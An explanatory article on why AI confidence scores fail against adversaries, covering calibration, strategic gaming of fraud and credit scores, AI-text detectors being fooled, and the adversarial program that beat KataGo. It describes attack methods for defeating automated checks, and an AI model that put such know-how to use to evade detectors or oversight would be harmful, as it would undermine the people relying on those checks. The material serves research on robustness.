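# Why an AI system's confidence can be wrong about people who try to defeat it

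## What a stated probability such as 94% means

Many AI systems attach a probability to their predictions. A bank's software may rate a payment as 94% likely to be fraud, and a game-playing program may put its chance of winning at 99%. Developers build such systems from records of past cases, so the percentages reflect how people behaved in those cases. People who learn about a system can change their behavior, and some of them profit when it is wrong.

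Before the bank uses its fraud-scoring system, analysts run it on test data. These are past payments that they kept out of the system's training, and the bank already knows which ones were fraud. Suppose 1,000 of these payments receive a score of 94%, and 940 of them were fraud. The score matches the actual rate of fraud, and statisticians call this match calibration.

### Calibration and the Brier score

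A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all cases that receive 94%, about 94% turn out as predicted; of all cases that receive 10%, about 10% do. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the subject, write the condition for a yes-or-no outcome as

$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

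where $X$ is the case, $f(X)$ is its score and $Y = +$ means that the event happens. The condition concerns groups of cases. A single payment is either fraud or honest, and neither result refutes a score of 94%. The survey quotes the UK Met Office on the same point: a dry day does not make an 80% forecast of rain wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast it should rain on about 80% of them.

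A longer run of payments tests the stated 94% more precisely. With 1,000 payments, chance can move the observed share of fraud by about 1.5 percentage points either way (a 95% margin), so 940 frauds are good evidence for a figure close to 94%. With 50 payments, 47 of them fraud, the margin is nearly 7 points.

Calibration matters because people base decision rules on stated probabilities. If blocking an honest payment costs the bank four times as much as letting a fraud through, the bank should block whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 4/(4+1), or 80%. That rule minimises cost only if about 80% of the payments given a score of 80% are fraudulent.

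Overconfidence means stating probabilities of success or correctness that are higher than the observed frequency. If only 800 of the 1,000 payments had been fraud, a system that labelled them all "fraud" with 94% confidence would have been overconfident. Low scores can be overconfident too. A system that scores payments at 2% when 10% of them are fraud is, in effect, 98% confident in the label "honest" but right only 90% of the time. An overconfident system's scores are therefore too close to 0 or 1.

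The usual grade for probability forecasts comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For yes-or-no events, the modern Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In the example, each of the 940 frauds contributes $(1-0.94)^2 = 0.0036$ and each of the 60 honest payments contributes $0.94^2 = 0.8836$:

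$$\frac{940 \times 0.0036 + 60 \times 0.8836}{1000} = 0.0564.$$

If the system had scored the same payments at 99%, the result would have been 0.0589. The extra 0.0025 is $(0.99-0.94)^2$, the penalty for poor calibration. The other 0.0564 remains even at perfect calibration, because the system gives 60 honest payments the same score as 940 frauds. Silva Filho and colleagues call the first part calibration loss and the second refinement loss.

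A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose that the test data hold another 9,000 payments, that each of them received 1%, and that 90 of them were fraud. Fraud then makes up 1,030 of 10,000 payments, a base rate of 10.3%. A forecaster who ignores every detail and states 10.3% each time is perfectly calibrated but does not help an investigator decide which payments to open. The system has the better Brier score, 0.0146 against 0.0924 for the constant forecast. Brier made the same comparison with ten real forecasts of rain, on three of which it rained. The forecaster scored 0.19, and a constant 30% would have scored 0.42. Brier's original scale ran from 0 to 2, so both figures halve on the modern one. He warned that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on language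 models that act as judges, ranks the Brier score above a pure calibration measure because a constant guess should not look strong.

Brier scores are comparable only on the same cases. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a forecast that gives every payment a 1% chance of fraud has a Brier score of 0.0099, close to the perfect score of 0, despite having no skill.

Accuracy does not guarantee calibration either. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives the example of a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) that always picks the likelier label and gives it a probability of 100%. No classifier could be more accurate, but this one would report 100% confidence for all 1,000 payments in the fraud example.

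### Risk scores, confidence in a label, and forecasts of success

People use the word "confidence" for figures that measure different things. The fraud score is a risk score about a person. It is the probability that this customer's payment is fraud, just as a lender's risk score is the probability that a borrower will default.

A classifier's confidence is the probability that its label is correct, whichever label it chooses. A payment with a 6% risk of fraud gets the label "honest" with 94% confidence. An analyst who sees only "94% confidence" on a screen cannot tell whether the payment's risk of fraud is 94% or 6%.

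The difference between confidence in the label and a risk score also affects tests of calibration. Suppose 1,000 payments have a fraud score of 94% and 900 of them are fraud, while another 1,000 have a score of 6% and 20 of them are fraud. The labels are right for 900 payments in the first group and 980 in the second, which is 94% of all 2,000. Confidence in the label therefore passes the test when the analyst pools the two groups. The risk score fails because the scores should have been 90% and 2%. Silva Filho and colleagues, writing mainly about problems with three or more classes, complain that later researchers do not always appreciate how much weaker a test of only the top label is.

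A stated probability can also be an agent's forecast of its own success. An agent here is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as winning a game or repairing a piece of software. To test a figure of 99%, one collects the occasions on which the agent stated 99% and counts the successes. Each outcome depends on what the agent does after it makes the forecast and, in a contest, on an opponent, meaning a person or program that gains when the system is wrong and acts to make it wrong. If an agent won 99% of its games against players who had never studied it, that record does not cover an opponent who has spent a month looking for its weaknesses.

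### What the 94% is conditional on

The 1,000 payments came from one period, and from customers and thieves who behaved as they did in that period. Written out in full, the analysts' finding is

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid \text{score } 0.94, \text{ old behaviour}) = 0.94.$$

The bank needs this probability for payments made while the system is in use. It equals the probability for the old payments if new payments arise in the same way and people keep acting as before. The bank assumes this rather than learning it from the test.

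Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a system's training and test data and the cases it is used on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, $P_{\text{old}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x,y)$. (The paper uses "test" data to mean the new cases, not held-out old ones.) Several different kinds of change fit this definition, and a calibrated score can fail under each of them even when nobody is trying to defeat the system.

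The base rate of fraud can change. Suppose the bank installs its system in a region where the ratio of frauds to honest payments is a tenth of what it was, but each kind of payment looks the same as before. For every 60 honest payments that score 94%, there are now 94 frauds with that score instead of 940. The true share of fraud at that score is therefore 94/154, or 61%, well below the 80% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. If the bank knows the new base rate, it can correct for this with simple arithmetic. In their survey, Silva Filho and colleagues allow for such changes but otherwise assume that a system is used in the setting where its developers calibrated it.

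The mix of cases can also change, and a score of 94% is an average over different kinds of payment. Perhaps 500 of the 1,000 payments were bank transfers, of which 490 were fraud, and 500 were card purchases, of which 450 were fraud. If card purchases later make up nine tenths of the payments with this score, the share of fraud falls to 90.8%, even though each type is as risky as before.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat a change in the relation between inputs and outcome as the hardest of the common kinds of shift. The same recorded details come to mean something else. For example, a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange might be a strong sign of theft one year and ordinary saving a few years later. They add that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift.

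Bayes' rule shows where an adversary's influence enters. The odds that a payment with this score is fraud are

$$\frac{P(\text{score } 0.94 \mid \text{fraud})}{P(\text{score } 0.94 \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}.$$

Honest customers mostly have no reason to care about the score, so the lower term of the first fraction tends to stay the same, but thieves can change the upper term and have every reason to. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes this pattern in security work at Cisco, where malicious cases change rapidly while benign ones stay comparatively stable. Berlin's method therefore ties each score to a false-positive rate, the share of benign cases that would trigger an alarm at that level. That rate can stay steady while the attackers change, but it does not give the probability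 that a flagged case is malicious.

### Overconfidence on familiar cases, and error after people adapt

A stated 94% can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is that the system may be overconfident even on cases like those it learned from. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that sorted 10,000 test images into vehicles and animals. Its scores were much too close to 0 and 1, even though nobody was trying to fool it. On the paper's fitted correction curve, a score of 94% for "vehicle" corresponds to an actual rate of about 59%. People can detect this error by comparing scores with outcomes on held-out images, and correct it by replacing each score with the matching frequency from that comparison. Statisticians call this recalibration.

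A system may also be calibrated on familiar cases but go wrong once people act against it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that nearly all data-mining methods assume that the process generating the data does not depend on what the data miner does. This assumption fails in fraud detection and spam filtering, because people learn to defeat the classifier after its release. A later paper with the same main title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), mentions fraudsters who replace one huge transaction with many small ones. Dalvi and colleagues also explain that methods for ordinary drift do not solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

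Test data cannot reveal this second fault. Suppose two banks use the same system and have identical test data. Thieves never hear of the system at the first bank, but at the second they work out within a week what raises a score and avoid it. Every statistic computed from the test data, including the Brier score, is the same for both banks. More test data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the frequency before the thieves adapted.

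Researchers know this, but their evaluations have often left it out. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), a fraud-detection method from Amazon, assumes that fraudsters will change their behaviour in response to past decisions. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), also on fraud detection, acknowledges that its own evaluation assumes stable data, while real fraud patterns evolve as adversaries adapt. Calibration research had a similar gap. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), most of the field long tested new methods only on data from the same distribution as the calibration data.

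Recalibrating on old data doesn't help much either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models that classify satellite images, reports a case in which a correction based on clean images left the calibration error under added cloud almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, recalibration can be worse for an image classifier than no recalibration. These results concern shift in general, not shifts chosen by an opponent, but an opponent has no reason to choose a milder one.

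A record of outcomes from actual use can reveal the fault. Franck and colleagues propose a running chart that compares each new prediction with what then happened and signals when calibration has probably been lost. This requires someone to collect the outcomes. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes software that Toronto used to predict when public beaches were safe for swimming. Its developer claimed over 90% accuracy, yet beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe, and city officials never checked the tool's performance over the summer. The tool failed even though bacteria do not adapt to forecasts. Checking it would have been fairly easy, since a water test gives the answer whatever the tool predicted. Decisions about people often prevent the outcome from being observed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that a lender learns who defaults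 only among the applicants it approved. Likewise, a bank that blocks every payment with a score of 94%, without investigating further, never finds out how many of them were fraud.

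## How people change their behaviour in response to a score

Thieves who learn what raises a fraud score will disguise their payments if doing so is worth the trouble. This is a strategic response, which is any change in behaviour that people make because of a prediction or the decision based on it. Computer scientists call the study of such responses strategic classification.

### When a change is worth its cost

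Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two moves. An institution publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people on the basis of recorded details $x$, which the field calls features. Each person then sees the rule and may change $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$. Acceptance counts as $+1$ and rejection as $-1$, and the person chooses $x'$ to maximise

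$$f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person makes a change only if some change that leads to acceptance costs less than 2. The number 2 only sets the units. For example, an applicant who values a loan at $200 will spend any amount below $200 to look creditworthy. The institution wants its decisions to match each person's true label. In this model the label depends on the original $x$, so it stays the same when people change how they look to the institution.

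Hardt and colleagues use school admissions as an example. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well, so the number of books at home should help a school predict success. But books are cheap, and parents who hear of the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and that, in the model's units, admission is worth 2 to parents and each extra book costs them 0.02. Parents will then buy up to 99 books, because the hundredth would bring the cost to 2. If the school sets its cut-off at 100 books, every home that owns even one book can qualify. If it sets the cut-off at 199, only homes that already had at least 100 books will qualify, so the school admits the children it wanted.

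With the higher cut-off, an honest family with 150 books has to buy another 49 to gain a place that it deserved from the start. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They point out that more cautious rules can make an institution more accurate while raising the bar for deserving applicants.

### Gaming and improvement

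When people change their features in response to a score, researchers call it gaming if the true outcome stays the same and improvement if it changes. Parents who buy books and leave them unread in an attic do nothing for their child's grades, but reading the books with the child may help. Paying off a debt makes a loan applicant less likely to default on a new loan, whereas borrowing from a friend to inflate a bank balance for a day does not.

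Real changes and faked ones affect calibration differently. Suppose 10% of borrowers with low debts default and 30% of borrowers with high debts do, and that the debt itself causes the difference. A borrower who pays down a high debt moves into the low-debt group and takes on its 10% risk, so a score of 10% for that group stays correct. A borrower who only hides the debt still has a 30% risk. If 500 such borrowers join 1,000 with truly low debts, the group will have 250 defaults among 1,500 loans, or about 17%.

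Some documented cases are clearly gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment in Indonesia in which researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported ownership by 16%, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programmes, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

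If everyone inflated a feature by the same amount, gaming would not make predictions worse, because people's ranking would stay the same and the institution could subtract the difference. Predictions get worse when some people game more than others, because a good record may then reflect either the quality the institution wants or skill at gaming. Gaming can even improve predictions if people who have that quality are also better at gaming. An employer looking for programmers might learn something from a test that only good programmers can trick. Björkegren and colleagues show this effect in a simulation and connect it to the economist Michael Spence's work on signalling, which explains how an action that takes money or effort can reveal a hidden quality.

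### What gaming does to a calibrated fraud score

In the earlier example, 940 of the 1,000 payments that scored 94% were fraud. Suppose another 10,000 payments scored 2%, and 200 of them were fraud. Both scores are calibrated. Now suppose that 70% of the thieves behind the high-scored frauds learn to make their payments look low-risk, while honest customers don't change their behaviour. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, these are the thieves for whom the disguise costs less than a successful payment is worth.

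The 658 disguised frauds move from the high band to the low one. Frauds now make up 282 of the 342 payments scored at 94% (82% of them) and 858 of the 10,658 payments scored at 2% (8% of them). The table repeats the calculation for other shares of thieves who disguise their payments.

| Share of high-scored thieves who adapt | Fraud among payments scored 94% | Fraud among payments scored 2% |
|---|---|---|
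| None | 94.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 61.0% | 9.6% |

When 70% adapt, the stated 94% is about one seventh too high, and the stated 2% is a quarter of the true rate. The high score is off by more percentage points, but the error in the low score is proportionally much larger.

The bank could easily miss this. If it blocks payments whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 80%, the high band still passes that test, so the blocked payments give staff little cause for alarm. Yet the bank used to stop 940 of the 1,140 frauds and now stops 282. Nobody checks the other 858 because the system rates those payments as safe. The Brier score rises from 0.023 to 0.080. Giving every payment the average probability of fraud would score 0.093, so the system has lost most of its advantage over that simple method. To find the fault, the bank would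 have to investigate some payments that look harmless. A random sample of 200 from the low band would contain about 16 frauds instead of the expected 4.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Most research on strategic classification is theoretical. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. However, they calculated the spammers' responses from an assumed cost function. Björkegren and colleagues instead paid people to game real rules.

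Researchers worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded how they used the phone, such as how many calls they made and texts they sent, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated digital credit, a small loan that lenders approve using phone records. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants according to characteristics, such as income or intelligence, that a rule inferred from their phone use.

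The researchers first measured how hard it was to change each behaviour. In some weeks participants earned nothing for changing their habits, and in others they received a simple offer, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. The researchers estimated that a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th.

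We can use these measurements to predict how people will respond to a rule. If a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a behaviour, and a change of size $d$ costs the person $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, then the person gains by changing until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at $d = \beta/c$. The ordinary rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and took away 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, because people with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The estimated values of $c$ were 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts. A typical participant who knew the rule should therefore make about one extra call a week and send about 11 fewer texts.

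To build the ordinary rule, the researchers used LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful features, and fitted it to behaviour without incentives. For the manipulation-aware rule they chose weights that would predict well after people had responded. With a single feature, and $y$ as the payment that the person ought to receive, this means choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the average of

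$$\left(y - \alpha - \beta\left(x + \frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2.$$

The ordinary method leaves out the term $\beta/c$. Including it reduces the weight on behaviours that are easy to change. In the rule for income, the deduction for an outgoing text fell from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, while the payment for a call fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), a later version of the study, reports that in the final weeks participants could earn 50 to 1,000 shillings (roughly 50 cents to $10) for using their phones in a way that led the rule to class them as, for example, high earners. The researchers assigned participants at random to the ordinary or the manipulation-aware rule, and either kept the rule hidden or disclosed it. Participants who got a disclosed rule saw its formula in everyday language and could move sliders to see how much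 different behaviour would earn. Nobody received a hidden rule for a characteristic after seeing a disclosed rule for the same characteristic.

The 2020 version of the study reports these typical errors (root mean squared errors) in the weekly payment, pooled over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.70 | $3.75 |
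| Incentives, rule hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Incentives, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. When participants knew the rule, the manipulation-aware version's error was 13% lower than the ordinary version's, and in weeks without incentives it was almost as accurate as the ordinary one. The revised paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), puts the loss from disclosure at 23% for the ordinary rule and 9.3% for the manipulation-aware one, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. The loss for the ordinary rule is well established, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

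Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real lending. The rules were weak predictors of income and intelligence scores, because phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in each, compared with 76% of the variation in phone activity. Björkegren and colleagues also chose the characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge that this favours cases sensitive to manipulation. Participants had discussed how to change their phone habits, which ordinary borrowers would have to work out for themselves. On the other hand, participants had only a week to respond to each rule, and borrowers have longer.

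The changes in behaviour are less clear than the loss of accuracy. Under the disclosed income rule, participants made about 12 more calls a week and sent about 16 fewer texts, and the rule rewarded both changes. But the standard errors were 9 calls and 15 texts, so either change could be due to chance.

### Old relationships under new incentives

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, which is now known as Goodhart's law. In 1976 another economist, Robert Lucas, argued that relationships found in past data may break down when the government changes its policy, because people adjust to the new policy, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law fits the parents who buy unread books. The Lucas critique is broader, since people may respond to new incentives without trying to influence any measure. *Dissecting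 Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Drivers who all follow a navigation system's advice can congest the road it rated fastest, though none of them means to manipulate the system.

In the American mortgage market before the financial crisis, the important response came from lenders rather than from the borrowers whom the models scored. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006. Lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors saw a few reported facts, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A lender who planned to sell the loan had little reason to look into anything else, such as how secure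 the borrower's job was.

As securitisation grew, interest rates came to depend almost entirely on the reported facts. Among borrowers who looked the same on paper, the pool of those who received loans worsened in ways the records did not show, so the same credit score went with a higher risk of default than before. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from the period of low securitisation and applied it to the later period. The model predicted too few defaults, and the shortfall was concentrated among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most. This concentration is the strongest evidence that the unreported information played a part, because a general fall in house prices could also push defaults above the forecast.

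### How much gaming to expect

One can reasonably argue that gaming is often limited, because people may not know the scoring rule, the features may be hard to change, and many people may never try.

The Kenyan experiment supports the point that a rule is harder to game when it is hidden. When participants knew only that the app would pay them for looking like high earners, they made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent about 14 more texts. Both changes were in the wrong direction, and neither was distinguishable from chance. The ordinary income rule's error was $3.24, no higher than the $3.55 in weeks without incentives. Disclosing the rule raised the error to $3.87.

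A secret rule may not stay secret, however. Hardt and colleagues warn that information about it can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues repeat a news report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Ordinary customers also form ideas about what lenders reward. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, the hope of qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving money in a mobile account.

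The cost of changing features also gives some protection against gaming, and observers may underestimate that cost. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the simple offers. They ranked the behaviours by cost fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and measured costs. But they put the costs too low, so they expected more gaming than took place.

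Wording is easy to change, so detectors of AI-written text should be easy to game. Such a detector estimates whether a program wrote a passage, and a student or a seller of fake reviews may want it to be wrong. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve detectors on a collection of more than six million generated texts, some of them altered to avoid detection, and found that the detectors were easily fooled. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The commercial detector Pangram rarely missed AI-written text or flagged human writing as AI-written, even when a tool designed to disguise AI text had altered it. It was the only one of the four that could keep wrongly flagged passages to 0.5% of human writing without losing accuracy. The researchers did not test writers who could check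 each draft against the detector and try again, so the low error rates may not hold for such writers.

People may also respond less rationally than the standard model assumes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology research which finds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and misjudge small probabilities. An applicant just below a cut-off may make a small adjustment, while one far below it gives up, even when the effort would be rational. Others may do more than they need to because they fear rejection. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) suggests that classification suffers less when people imitate one another instead of working out their own best response.

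An institution that expects too much gaming makes a different mistake, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. In the admissions example, the school raised its cut-off to 199 because it assumed that every family would buy books if doing so was worthwhile. A family with 150 books that never hears of the rule buys none, so the school rejects a child it wanted to admit. Lv and colleagues show that such errors can occur, but how often they occur depends on how people behave in each setting, which an institution has to measure.

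A low score can become badly wrong even if few people try to defeat the system. In the fraud example, when only 10% of the high-scored thieves adapt, the fraud rate among payments scored 94% barely changes, but the rate among those scored 2% rises by almost half. Frauds are rare among low-scored payments, so adding 94 disguised ones to the 200 already there makes a large difference.

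## How an opponent finds the cases a system gets wrong

One person can do as much damage as a crowd by searching for a system's mistakes and repeating them. Suppose a bank's fraud detector misjudges one ordinary payment in a million. Over 10 million payments it makes about 10 mistakes, which few banks would worry about. Then a thief discovers a kind of payment that the detector always passes, and sends 5,000 of them. The detector gets all 5,000 wrong, which brings its total to about 5,010 mistakes and makes its overall error rate about 500 times as high as before.

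### Average error and worst-case error

Let $p(x)$ be how often a case $x$ comes up in ordinary use, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the system gets it wrong. The average error is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x),$$

while the worst-case error is the largest value of $e(x)$ over all the cases an opponent could bring about. A tiny $p(x)$ keeps a mistake out of the average, but it gives no protection against someone who can choose $x$.

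Ordinary testing estimates a system's average error rate. If the system gets one payment in a million wrong, a random test set of 1,000 payments has about a 0.1% chance of including one of those errors, so the testers will almost certainly see none. They can rightly conclude that errors are rare among similar payments, but they will have learned almost nothing about whether a thief can find one.

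How many attempts the thief needs depends on how much each failure reveals. Blind guessing would take about a million attempts on average. If every failure let the thief rule out half the remaining possibilities, 20 attempts would be enough, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. Real feedback is rarely that good, but a score such as 94% or 91% reveals more than a simple accept or reject.

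### Repeated attempts

A defence that looks strong against one attempt can be weak against many. If it holds with probability $q$ each time, and the attempts are independent (the result of one has no bearing on the others), it survives $n$ attempts with probability $q^n$. For a defence that holds 94% of the time,

$$0.94^{10} \approx 0.54 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.94^{50} \approx 0.045.$$

A system with a 94% chance of resisting each attack has a 54% chance of resisting 10 independent attacks in a row and a 4.5% chance of resisting 50. For a 94% chance of resisting all 50, it would need a 99.88% chance of resisting each one.

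Real attempts are not independent, and this can raise or lower the chance that one succeeds. A fixed program that rejects a payment today will reject an identical one tomorrow, so a thief who submits the same payment 50 times has no better chance than one who submits it once. The 94% may also be an average over opponents of different skill. If 94 thieves in 100 never succeed and the other six always do, the defence has a 94% chance of surviving 50 attempts by a randomly chosen thief.

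The defender does worse if the thief learns from failed attempts. Suppose the thief's chance of success starts at 6% and rises by one percentage point after each failure. The defence then has a 33% chance of surviving 10 attempts, compared with 54% if the thief's chance stays at 6%. After the first success, the thief can repeat what worked. The formula covers only the time to the first breach, so it leaves out the losses that follow.

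### A program trained to beat KataGo

Researchers have studied this kind of search in detail using the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network takes a position and mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo searches possible continuations and uses the network to rate the resulting positions. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, which are steps that extend or revisit a line of play.

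KataGo learned from tens of millions of games against itself, a method called self-play. Training adjusted the win estimate to predict which side went on to win each game. The figure that KataGo learned to state is therefore

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{position, opponent plays like KataGo}).$$

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but they did not use its weights. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained. The attacker started from a random network and learned from its games against KataGo. It used only its own moves as training examples, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

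An attacker that starts out playing randomly would lose almost every game against a strong opponent and learn little. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a later version whenever it won more than half of its games. Once it could beat the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first attacker this process produced exploited the way a game of Go ends. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, a player scores nothing for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's areas, KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo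 from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Running the same training again on the repaired KataGo program produced a different attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. In one game analysed by an expert on the team, the attacker set up the small group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

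The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 visits per move. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker was nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and earned a beginner's ranking. A weak human could thus beat the attacker, which could beat KataGo, even though KataGo would easily beat the same human. The attack had been prepared for KataGo, and the attacker still predicted KataGo's replies when it played against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

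People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games (93%) against the strongest program then available on the server, which had no connection to the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against several of the best Go programs. Finding the attack took a lot of computation, but people could then use it without repeating the search.

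KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of ordinary use had in effect tested KataGo on a very large set of positions, but hardly any of them exposed these weaknesses.

### Confidence above 99% in losing games

In games against the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attacker's estimates for the same games were less extreme and changed much more slowly.

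Wang and colleagues looked at 250 games in which they used the first attack against KataGo playing without search. After its last move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every game, but it won only three, or 1.2%. Its Brier score on those forecasts was at least 0.978, where 1 is the worst possible score. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

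The same estimates could have been well calibrated in self-play, because rings of this kind are very uncommon in normal games. Suppose KataGo gives a 99% chance of winning in a million self-play positions, and 100 of them contain a ring in danger. If KataGo lost from all 100, its observed success rate would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points. Training that minimises average error therefore puts very little pressure on the system to correct such a mistake.

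Self-play can also hide the mistake altogether. A player that misjudges a ring as safe won't defend it, but an opponent with the same fault won't attack it. The player with the ring then wins, which seems to confirm the 99%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so that the program settles on a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings.

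The 99% can be read as a judgement of the position under good play or as a forecast of KataGo's own result. For much of a typical game, a high figure was reasonable as a judgement of the position, because a competent human could have taken over and won easily. It was far off as a forecast, because KataGo was going to overlook the danger to its ring. A forecaster who knew only who was playing could have put KataGo's chance of winning at 2.7% before the first move and been right about the 1,000 games. Once the ring could no longer be saved, the high figure was wrong in both senses, but KataGo's estimate often stayed high for several more moves.

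Neural networks can forecast these games accurately. In the 250 games above, the attacker's network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% on average shortly before the end, and it won 98.8% of them. Unlike KataGo, it had trained on games of this type.

Another experiment suggests that the ring causes the error. The researchers took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone to break the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu hypothesises that information passes around the ring inside the network, which cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and overestimate how safe the stones are.

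### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 Wu added examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training, so that about 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with the attack under way. This worked well against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, reports that a network from May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that attacker without any search. With search, the network won all 400 games.

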